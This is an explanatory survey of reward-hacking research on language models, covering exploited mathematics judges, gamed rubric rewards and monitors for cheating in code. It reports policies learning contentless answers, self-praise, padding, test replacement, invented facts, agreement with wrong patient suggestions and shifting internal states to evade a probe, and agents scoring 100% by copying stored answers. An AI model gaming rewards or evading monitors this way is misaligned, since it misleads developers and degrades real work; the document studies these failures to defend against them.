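Fine-tuning made the small model better at judging ordinary answers but much worse at judging empty ones. The accuracy test could not reveal this because the policy's ordinary answers almost never take these forms. Higher accuracy did not cause the weakness, since xVerify was even more accurate and the policy never exploited it. When Huang and colleagues also trained a larger policy against a version of xVerify, the rewards stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the true ones.

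Huang and colleagues had guessed that their policy was too weak to exploit the original small judge model. Later, a much smaller policy exploited the same judge in the one run where a pattern that the judge accepted had become common enough. The policy's strength may therefore have mattered less than how often it produced such a pattern.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm from a judge's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. In one study they describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The policy could not learn to trigger these errors, and it still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with correct rewards.

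In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested checker errors that a policy can reproduce. They modified an otherwise perfect arithmetic checker to pass some wrong answers. One version accepted any answer containing a certain polite opening word. The policy learned to add the word and kept doing most of the arithmetic, but it stopped improving. Another version accepted any answer containing the name of a programming language. The policy then wrote imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

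Egashira and colleagues also planted a semantic error in the checker, making it count near misses as correct. When the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer, the policy stopped improving too early. When it accepted them on only one side, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the policy ended up worse, probably because the rewards pushed all its estimates in one direction.

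### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues classed problems as hard if the initial policy solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved them five to seven times. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems. In 7 pairs the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

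The judges were no more gullible on hard problems. Early in training they accepted 14.7% of the contentless answers in both sets. The difference lies in GRPO's comparison of each answer with the rest of its group. In a group of eight answers, if the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Suppose the policy fails a hard problem seven times and the judge accepts its eighth answer, a lone symbol. Then q is 1/8 and the symbol gets an advantage of about 2.5. If the judge accepts five honest answers and two symbols on an easy problem, q is 7/8 and each symbol gets about 0.35. Across the actual runs, an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

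An exploit also has less advantage over honest answers on easy problems. A pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. The judges accepted 61% to 67% of all answers on the easy problems, so a pattern with a false-pass rate of 60% would do no better than honest answers there. The same pattern would do far better on the hard problems, where the judges accepted about 20% of answers.

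The two sets also came partly from different sources, and the researchers did not train on hard and easy problems from a single source. But the gap in advantage remained when they compared only problems from one collection.

### Blocking one pattern, and later takeovers

Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-pass rate, and the policy still exploited the same pattern first as it had in the original runs. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first, and the policy moved to another one only 10 and 20 steps later.

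Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, and the false-pass rate in none. In the fourth run, exposure predicted text posing as a system message, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge also accepted 26% of the starting policy's outputs, so the pattern had almost no advantage over an ordinary attempt.

Exposure does not predict what happens after the first takeover. In three of the six runs with only two planted patterns, the second pattern later displaced the first, although its exposure at the start had been low. One judge accepted a lone symbol 69% of the time and a stock opening 86% of the time. Once nearly every answer was a lone symbol, the average reward would be about 0.69, so a stock opening would earn more than the average. In all six runs where Lyu and colleagues saw a second takeover, the new pattern had the higher false-pass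 rate. The new pattern must also still appear in the policy's answers. In one run, the pattern that the judge accepted more often had already disappeared from them, so the first pattern stayed in place.

A developer can also retrain the judge to reject a whole class of patterns. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 solutions, each cut off after its first sentence and labelled incorrect, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges accepted the ten contentless answers less than 1% of the time on average, although none of the ten was in the added data, and they stayed accurate on ordinary answers. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against the retrained judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which similar retraining prevented every collapse that false passes had caused, but a new search still found text that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

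### What an audit before training can establish

Lyu and colleagues' audit needed only 4,000 responses from the policy for each set of problems, about 5% of what the policy produces in one training run. With those samples and the judge's false-pass rates, a developer can rank known patterns and compare judges for a particular policy. For example, one of two newer judges accepted a lone symbol on 85% of problems but almost none of the other patterns. The other accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems. The researchers calculated that the policy would hardly ever earn a reward from that judge by using these patterns, so they did not train against it.

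The audit covers only the patterns on its list. The detectors also ignored any response that contained real mathematical work, so they would have missed the polite opening word in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, which the policy combined with ordinary arithmetic. A larger policy may also find patterns that nobody has listed.

A low exposure does not establish that a judge is safe, because it depends on the policy and the length of training. In the three runs without planted patterns, the policy did not exploit even the most vulnerable judge within 300 steps. At an exposure below 0.03, the fitted formula predicts the first takeover after step 10,000, although that is far outside the range of the data. But 7-billion-parameter policies exploited the judges of Huang and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues without any planted patterns, so the small policy's results do not show that larger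 policies would leave a judge unexploited.

Planting patterns also does not show how they become common in practice. It does give some evidence that frequency causes exploitation, since the policy exploited none of the patterns at the lowest dose, 2 of 112 at the middle dose and 7 of 112 at the highest. But the trend fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and all 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three versions of one policy.

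The timing formula probably needs refitting for each training set-up. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 training runs on programming tasks and found that a policy that cheated more often at the start could take longer to reach the point of cheating most of the time. The order of the problems, the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and chance all affected the timing. Even when predictions were based on five full runs of the same set-up, they missed the point at which cheating typically started in further runs by an average of 24%. The paper's simulator, which learned from ten runs of a smaller model, reduced the error to 11%, but it needs those runs as well as an audit.

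Lyu and colleagues measured exposure only on the starting policy, and both of its factors can change as the policy learns. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a judge's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. If a pattern has come to dominate those outputs, the second measurement will show it, but by then the policy may have stopped doing mathematics.

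## Language-model judges with written marking criteria

The judges of mathematics answers could compare each one with the correct answer, but a question about a child's fever has many acceptable answers, and a judge has to decide whether each one is complete, clear and safe. These words are as open-textured as "vehicle", so developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of written criteria for each question, and use the resulting score as the reward. Researchers call this rubric-based reinforcement learning.

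### How a rubric divides a standard

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define a rubric as a set of criteria, each covering a dimension such as correctness, completeness, clarity or safety. In a common version, the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the policy receives

reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all the criteria

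For a medical question, separate criteria might require an answer to list at least three symptoms, advise seeing a doctor, and use plain language. Each is easier to check than whether the answer is "good", and a developer can see where an answer lost points. But the policy can also gain from each criterion separately. If ten criteria have equal weight and an answer meets six, adding a stock sentence about seeing a doctor can raise its score from 0.6 to 0.7. If no criterion covers length or relevance, the extra sentence can't lower the score.

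A rubric can fail because the judge marks an unmet criterion as met, or because the criteria leave out something important even though the judge marks them all correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both failures. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three leading models not used in training marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

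Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. On a separate set of answers, the strong judge agreed with human experts about as well as the panel models did, so some of the panel's rejections of its marks may be errors.

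The judges wrongly credited criteria in three ways, about equally often. They accepted part of a requirement as the whole, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong judge, but in almost the same proportions.

### Adding a known bias to a judge

It is hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit a bias in an ordinary judge, because the judge has several biases and nobody has a perfect measure of an answer's quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a bias themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against the rubric. A second judge looks only for one chosen feature and returns 1 if it finds it and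 0 otherwise. The training reward is the rubric score plus 0.5 times the second judge's verdict.

The four features were particular words, a warm tone, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy once for each feature on each of two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical conversations. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were the warm tone on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench, perhaps because those features were too rare there for the policy to discover.

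The researchers date the onset of exploitation to the step at which two measures both reach their thresholds: the average gap between the training reward and the rubric score, and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the feature. The feature earns a bonus of 0.5, so an average gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers are getting it. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%, and took the step that came up most often as the onset.

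| Dataset and feature | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 pairs | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench, warm tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

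Exploiting a bias hurt performance on the real task. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the untrained policy scored 31.7, and training without an added bias raised the score to 33.3. The three policies that had exploited a bias on VerInstruct scored between 23.7 and 27.3, worse than before training. On HealthBench, training without an added bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policy that exploited a bias toward particular words scored 44.4 and the one that exploited a bias toward a warm tone scored 43.2, so both kept a little of that gain, while the policy that praised itself fell to 36.1. Self-praise took the longest to learn and lowered scores the most on both datasets.

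These are artifact exploits by design, because the second judge rewards a feature whether or not it improves the answer. Real biases are probably less tidy than a bonus of either 0 or 0.5.

### Features that accompany good work

The odds ratio in the table compares how often a feature appears in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. Wang and colleagues count an answer as good if its rubric score is above 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups. If 20 of 100 good answers and 30 of 100 poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 20/80 = 0.25 for good answers and 30/70 ≈ 0.43 for poor ones, so the odds ratio is about 0.58.

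On each dataset, the features with higher odds ratios became common earlier in training, probably because training reinforces whole answers. If a warm closing often appears in answers that get a high rubric score anyway, training makes the closing more common along with everything else in those answers. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, so its bonus had to make up for a lower rubric score.

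The pattern is less exact across datasets, since the highest ratio, 1.09, belongs to the third onset. It also rests on six runs with one small policy, though the order held when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0. The exposure results for mathematics judges showed that how common a feature is at the start also matters, and the odds ratio does not measure this.

Once exploitation began, how fast it spread depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When asked directly, the policy produced the fixed format in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for each of the other three features. The fixed format also spread much more slowly after its onset.

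### Fuller answers that were worse

A policy's answers can also get worse even when the judge applies the rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from the strong-judge medical run with the same model before training. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them.

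The judges without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the policy was responding to how the rubrics were weighted. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the penalizing criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, although the judges without rubrics did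 not rate the answers any safer.

A rubric is likely to come out this way because its writer can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every way an answer could be false, padded or irrelevant.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. As answers to the same prompt met more presence-based criteria, they also grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The proportion of false claims was almost unrelated to these criteria, so the answers probably gained errors mainly by saying more. Training a policy on rebalanced rubrics would test the explanation more directly, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not do this.

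The judges without rubrics also had some criteria. Their instructions named the qualities in the table and told them to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That is sensible for medical advice, but it makes the reversal somewhat less surprising. It would be good to know whether doctors shared the preference.

### Why this is a semantic exploit

The rubric mistakenly counts an answer as good if it contains enough of the listed statements, whatever else it contains. Hart's judge made a similar mistake when he took three features of an ordinary car as the definition of a vehicle. The rubric-writer lists the parts of a typical good answer, and the policy produces answers that have those parts but are not good.

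The tests from the park support this classification. The same models judged the answers worse when they read the same text without the rubric, so the evidence was not misleading. The three panel models come from different companies and, as a panel, still preferred the trained policy when they used the rubrics, so the policy did not depend on a quirk of one judge. There is no irrelevant feature to remove, because most of the added statements are what the criteria reward.

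The weak judge's errors are harder to classify. Anyone can describe the mistake of accepting one symptom when a criterion requires three, but a stronger judge given the same criterion usually avoids it.

### A stronger judge, or an earlier stop

Using the stronger judge throughout training reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. It did not remove the preference for the untrained model, because the stronger judge still applied the same rubric.

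A strong judge can be too expensive to mark every answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies against GPT-4o-mini. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, only to check the policies every 20 steps on questions from another benchmark. In their medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge kept rising and reached 72%. A developer who saw both curves could have stopped training at the peak.

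Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They gave the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In the weak-judge runs, this measure stopped improving at about the time the panel's score did. In the strong-judge runs, it kept improving to the end, even though the answers had become worse by the judges' overall assessment.

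CHERRL tested an agent that reads the training logs and compares early answers with later ones, without access to the separate rubric scores. Its estimates of the onset were off by an average of 20 steps over the six runs, mostly because of one large error on the fixed format. Two simpler monitors, which read samples from one step at a time, each missed three of the six runs.

### Dropping criteria at random

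The main remedy in *Rubric Dropout* is to remove a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at every training step. The reward uses the same remaining criteria for all answers to a prompt, so the policy still learns from a fair comparison. A shortcut that satisfies only "well-organized", such as opening every answer with a tidy list, earns nothing when that criterion is removed, while an answer that is better on many criteria still scores well under most selections.

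Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score for the 8-billion-parameter policy over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peak scores were much closer, at 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with it in medicine, and 67.5% and 69.8% in science. After the peak in science, the score fell by 21.5 points without dropout and by 16.4 with it. Dropout therefore slows the decline but doesn't stop it, and a developer who can recognize the peak gains more by stopping training there.

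In medicine, removing 60% of the criteria left the policy slightly worse than removing none, so more dropout was not always better. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse than no remedy, scoring 27.0%. That method may concentrate the reward on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the stronger judge's scores further.

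Dropout can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. If 90% of a rubric's weight rewards the presence of statements, a random half of the rubric will on average have the same imbalance.

### Testing generated rubrics before training

Since experts are expensive, developers often have a language model write the rubrics. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. One model wrote a rubric for each question, a second wrote an answer designed to score well under it, and a third scored that answer against an honest one. A fourth step checked the designed answer against a certificate, which is a prepared statement of what the evidence does and doesn't support. The rubric failed if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one.

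One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection and gave no such probability. The generated rubric still awarded 20 of its 100 points for the answer 0.0%, on the grounds that there were no trials. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100, while one that honestly explained that the number couldn't be derived scored 36. This is a semantic exploit because the rubric treats missing evidence as evidence of no effect.

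Rubrics from 11 models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 questions. On 45 questions chosen because at least two of three reference models had already failed on them, the failure rate was 36% to 98%. Rubrics that followed the certificates failed on none of the 45, so a safe rubric was possible, but its writer would have needed to know what the certificate contained. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat, but rubrics from the three models tested with it still failed on 22%, 36% and 49% of the 45 questions.

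These rates depend heavily on which model does the final check, comparing answers with certificates. Qin and colleagues changed only that model and kept one set of rubrics, answers and scores fixed. The failure rate rose from 33.3% to 75.6% with one replacement and to 66.7% with another. The checking model is also a language-model judge, so the stress test has the same weakness as the rubrics it tests.

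A developer can also use attacks to repair a rubric. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write a poor answer that meets every criterion and another to revise the rubric to catch it, for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that did this but placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The revision added a check on the location.

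The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.09% of the time, compared with 70.11% for rubrics written in one attempt and 73.97% for the best earlier method, from *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Chasing the Tail* argues that the main weakness of rubric-based rewards is failing to distinguish excellent answers from very good ones. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. But the same model served as attacker, quality judge and repairer, so any fault it doesn't detect will stay in the rubric. Each repair also starts from a known exploit, as the patches to the simulated regulations did.

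### A tuned judge and mechanical checks

Developers can also try to tune a judge until it agrees with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 code directories, it gave exactly the same rating as senior engineers on 12 of the 15 (80%). On the full set of 54, which included those 15, agreement was 51.9%. If the judge still matched the engineers on the same 12, it matched them on only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

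Part of this drop may come from the labels, because people rated only the first 15 directories and a model tuned to their ratings labelled the other 39. Even so, a developer who looked only at the first 15 would have trusted the judge far too much.

Wahi rewrote the judge's rubric and added instructions over four rounds, but agreement on the full set never rose above the initial 46.3%. The one change that helped was making the judge write its reasons before its score, with the rubric unchanged. This raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of only five directories.

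The tuning loop itself had loopholes. One proposed revision replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for everything. Since 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program selected this version as the best. In an artifact exploit on another task, an optimizer added phrases the judge rewarded to every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding defects did not improve.

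Wahi's remedy is a set of fixed checks that a language model cannot overrule. They reject a revision that changes the required output format, adds too many examples or tells the system to read files. Another safeguard is a test case that a system can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score reveals the cheating. An accidental case of this kind exposed agents that had scored 100% by copying stored answers. Without access to the files, the same system scored 68.1%.

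The fixed checks rejected or reversed changes 13 times in about 50 rounds of revision. Six of these were reversals after a measured pass rate had fallen, and in some tasks a language-model judge produced that rate. Mechanical checks work well for conditions that a programmer can write down in advance, such as "contains no instruction to open a file". Wahi lists no mechanical remedy for a judge that ranks a stray semicolon above an illegal contract term, or for one that rejects a correct explanation because it lacks the expected phrase.

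## Penalising cheating in code: judges told the purpose against classifiers trained on labels

Tests define success in a programming task as returning the right outputs for a list of inputs. A model can meet this definition by storing the listed answers or changing the tests, so developers add a check for cheating and penalise the model when the check finds some. The check can be a language-model judge told what cheating is, or a classifier trained on labelled examples. Researchers have tried both.

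The rule's term, "cheats on the task", has borderline cases of its own. For example, some programs solve small inputs properly and return a fixed guess for large ones, which a reviewer could call cheating or an honest best effort.

### Detecting cheats without training pressure

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared several checks for cheating without training a model against any of them. They gave coding agents 154 hard problems with test files that the agents could read and edit, but hid up to ten other tests per problem. One check ran the hidden tests, and another looked for edits to the test files. A further check used language-model judges, which read the problem and the agent's final program. The judges' instructions defined cheating as passing tests by illegitimate means instead of solving the problem.

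The better judges made few mistakes. Among 308 submissions from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, GPT-5 missed two of the 12 cheats and raised three false alarms. Both missed cheats were on a problem with a faulty test. GPT-5 had not seen the tests, so a program written to pass the faulty one may have looked like an honest mistake. GPT-4.1 made no errors on problems with an unambiguous right answer, but only about four of the cheats were on such problems. People also mainly reviewed submissions that some check had flagged, so a cheat that escaped every check would not count as a miss.

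Hidden tests were less reliable. Across three agents, 14 submissions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were cheats, three were fixed-guess programs, and four were honest programs that were too slow or overlooked an unusual input. Three more fixed-guess programs passed every hidden test. Claude Code also cheated on three problems and still failed the visible tests, so checking only successful programs for cheating would have missed these attempts. The file check flagged Google's Gemini for deleting the test script, but Gemini did so after writing correct programs.

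Judges may do worse on longer tasks. Gabor and colleagues cite results on such tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. GPT-5 missed one in six cheats, the same share as on shorter tasks, but it wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest work instead of 1%.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) reports much weaker results on 517 synthetic transcripts of coding sessions, 249 of them honest. The transcripts averaged 26 turns, and three engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when given one transcript at a time and 63% when given several to compare.

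These scores average the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, over the honest and cheating classes, so they don't show the share of cheats caught. On this set, tossing a coin would score about 50% and calling everything honest would score about 33%. A judge that never raised a false alarm would reach 45% by catching one cheat in eight. Claude Opus 4.5 came close to this on single transcripts, where it never flagged an honest one but missed most cheats.

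Comparison probably helps because honest solutions show what the task required. GRPO already produces a group of answers to each problem, so a judge could compare them during training. But the judges did worse when only a quarter of the group was honest than when 90% was. Comparison would therefore help less once cheating had spread through a training run, which is when the developer would most need it.

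The judges were also better at identifying mechanical cheats, such as altered tests, than cheats that depended on context or intent, while people identified both kinds well. Judges sometimes excused a cheat because the user in the transcript had accepted the work, even though the user had not noticed the cheat.

### Training against a judge and a probe

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 992 programming problems, with penalties from both kinds of check. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for being valid code. A flaw in the set-up let a program replace the tests with its own. The researchers did not tell the model to use the flaw or train it on examples of doing so.

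Each condition had ten runs with different random seeds, and each run lasted 400 steps with 256 programs per step. A run counted as cheating if cheats came to outnumber correct programs or if the policy largely stopped producing correct programs. Without a penalty, all ten runs counted as cheating.

The judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model. Its instructions explained how the tests worked and described cheating in general terms, but did not mention the flaw. The other check was a probe, a small classifier whose input is the numbers a network computes internally as it generates text. The researchers trained it on labelled examples of deception in unrelated tasks. A program lost 3 points whenever the check's score crossed a threshold.

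Most runs cheated under either penalty. When the researchers tested the trained policies with the flaw removed, those trained under the judge solved 12.7% of problems, slightly more than the original model, and those trained under the probe solved slightly fewer than the original model.

For comparison, the researchers built artificial checks by flipping a random share of the true labels. Checks with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as the real ones, both at suppressing cheating and at improving the policy's programs. The 70% check did so even though the real checks had been more accurate before training, when the judge was right on 86% of a test set and the probe on 76%.

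### Why the random errors did less harm

As in the park example, an agent cannot learn to trigger an error that occurs at random each time the check runs. Whether the check deters cheating also depends on the size of the rewards. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points before any penalty. If the check catches a share c of cheats, a cheat earns 3.5 − 3c on average. When cheating began to spread, about 35% of honest attempts succeeded, so an honest attempt earned an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55. If the check wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts, that falls to 1.55 − 3f. Cheating therefore earns less than an honest attempt only if c − f is above 0.65.

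Wong and colleagues give this calculation for the 90% check. The table extends it to the other checks, using the real checks' error rates before training.

| Check | Cheats caught | False alarms | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for trying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
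| Judge | 67.3% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

With the 90% check, the policy gets more reward by trying to solve the problem than by cheating. With the 70% check, cheating yields about twice as much reward as trying, so deterrence cannot explain why that check did as well as the real ones.

A better explanation is that the real checks changed. With the error rates in the table, the judge made cheating and trying almost equally rewarding, so it should have deterred cheating better than the 70% random check. But in the first three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% as the policy adapted to it. If a judge's catch rate drops from 67% to 25%, for instance, a cheat earns 2.75 points, whereas under the random check it still earns 1.40 because rewording the cheat doesn't change the odds of being caught.

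The probe's case is less clear because it already favored cheating by 0.71 points before training, about as much as the 70% check did, although the probe was more accurate overall. Part of its poor result therefore came from missing half of the cheats at the start.

The calculation also only averages over problems. On a problem that the policy never solves, an honest attempt earns 0.2 under the 90% check, while a cheat still earns 0.8. This helps explain why easier problems reduced cheating here, as they did with the mathematics judges. On the easiest set of problems, only 60% of runs without a penalty cheated, and cheating began about 70 steps later on average.

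Nobody can build the random-error checks for a real task, because building them requires the true labels. But their success suggests that developers should measure how often a check makes errors and also test whether a policy can learn to cause them.

Against the judge, the policy mostly found artifact exploits. The judge's errors were related to how a program was presented, not to what it did, even though the judge had been instructed to disregard a program's descriptions of itself. The researchers tested 70 features of presentation and found that 37 were related to the judge's errors, each weakly.

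When trained against the probe, the policy first relied on mistakes the probe already made. Once cheating was common, the policy's internal states also shifted, so the probe gave the same text a lower score. This shift occurred mainly in the layer the probe read and a nearby layer.

### Stronger judges, reasoning and larger penalties

GLM 5.1, a more capable judge, had almost the same accuracy as Qwen3 235B before training, at 85%. But policies trained under GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% under Qwen. Among the four judges tested, the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training.

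However, policies trained only against the Qwen judge also fooled the other three, whose accuracy on those policies' programs fell by 30% to 34%. In the park example, a separately trained classifier disagreed with the first, which pointed to an artifact. Here the judges shared much of the weakness, so a panel of all four would have protected the task less than four independent judges would.

Reasoning before scoring helped Qwen as a judge but made GLM 5.1 worse. GLM 5.1 seems to have become more susceptible to justifications in the program when it reasoned.

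When the penalty was small or the check rarely fired, the policy cheated without needing to evade detection. Larger penalties suppressed more cheating but also strengthened the policy's incentive to lower the probe's score. With a penalty proportional to that score, capped at twice the reward for a correct program, the policy ended up producing only incorrect programs in 40% of runs. Almost every program was losing points, so the easiest way to gain reward was to produce programs that the probe scored low.

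A developer can instead discard flagged programs, so that the policy learns nothing from them. Discarding programs flagged by the probe prevented the shift in internal states, but the policy still exploited the probe's existing mistakes. Discarding programs flagged by the judge brought no benefit.

Even discarding programs according to the true labels failed in four of ten runs, because the labels defined cheating too narrowly. They covered only programs that successfully replaced the tests and did not solve the problem, so failed attempts to cheat and correct programs that also replaced the tests stayed in the training data and made the behavior more common.

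Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on cheats from three earlier runs that had no penalty. It was right 93.5% of the time on held-out examples. When they repeated those three runs with the new probe, the policy did not cheat in any of them. The probe also suppressed cheating in seven runs with new seeds, but in those runs the policy's internal states shifted as much as they had under the ordinary probe.

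### Medical advice and biographies

The same researchers tested their conclusions on two tasks in which cheating is less mechanical. In the medical task, the policy answered patients' questions, each followed by a leading question that suggested a diagnosis. Half the suggestions were wrong. An answer earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. The policy learned to agree with patients even though correct answers earned more points.

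Penalties from the ordinary judge had some effect on the rate of wrong agreement, but penalties from the ordinary probe had none. The researchers then lowered both thresholds to catch more cases, used easier questions, and switched to a stronger judge. They also discarded the answers flagged by the probe instead of penalizing them. The rate of wrong agreement fell by 23.2 percentage points with the judge and 22.4 with the probe, to about the level of a policy trained without the reward for agreement. The share of correct answers fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge.

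The probe achieved this with many false alarms. At its new threshold, it caught 75% of wrong agreements in a test set but also flagged 48% of the other answers, up from 18% and 10% at the old threshold. A false alarm does less harm when the developer only discards the answer, since the policy loses an example rather than points.

The other task was to write a one-paragraph biography. The reward combined the number of facts, the share that Wikipedia supported, and the quality of the writing. When the researchers doubled the weight on the number of facts, the policy made facts up. Neither the ordinary judge nor the ordinary probe helped. The improved judge reduced the rate of biographies with invented facts by 86.2 percentage points, while the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of invented passages in its test data but only about 30% of those that appeared during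 training.

Part of the problem was that the judge looking for cheating read the biography without the Wikipedia article. A stronger judge may have done better because it knew more of the facts. Wikipedia supported 32% of the policy's claims with the improved judge, compared with 11% without a penalty and 49% when training used the original weights.

### Labels for attempted and successful cheats

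The four runs that failed despite true labels suggest that a check should recognize attempts to cheat, whether or not they work. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HACKTRACE* with 173,561 records of Qwen3-8B writing programs in up to three rounds. The model could edit the tests in some tasks and only read them in others. The researchers prompted it to pass the tests by any means necessary, so the records contained many cheats.

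GPT-5.4 labelled most of the records after reading the files and the test results, including results on hidden tests. A person checked 305 of the labels and agreed with 97% of them. The classifiers in this study therefore learned what counts as cheating from a language-model judge that had more evidence than they would have.

The researchers trained each classifier twice, once on labels that counted every attempted cheat and once on labels that counted only those that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. They measured how often a classifier scored an attempted cheat higher than an honest record on the same problem, which random guessing would do half of the time.

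When the model could edit the tests, classifiers trained on attempts to cheat ranked the pair correctly 95% to 99.8% of the time, compared with 13% to 65% for those trained on successes. Most attempts had failed, so the success labels grouped them with honest failures, and many classifiers learned to score them low. The difference remained when both sets of labels had the same number of positive examples. In the read-only tasks, where most cheats succeeded, the difference was much smaller, and some classifiers did equally well with either set of labels.

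For comparison, the study also used an untrained Qwen3-8B as a judge, asking it whether a submission took a shortcut instead of solving the problem. The researchers set every check to flag 1% of honest records.

| Check | Cheats caught | Extra time per record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B as a judge | 68% | 36 ms |
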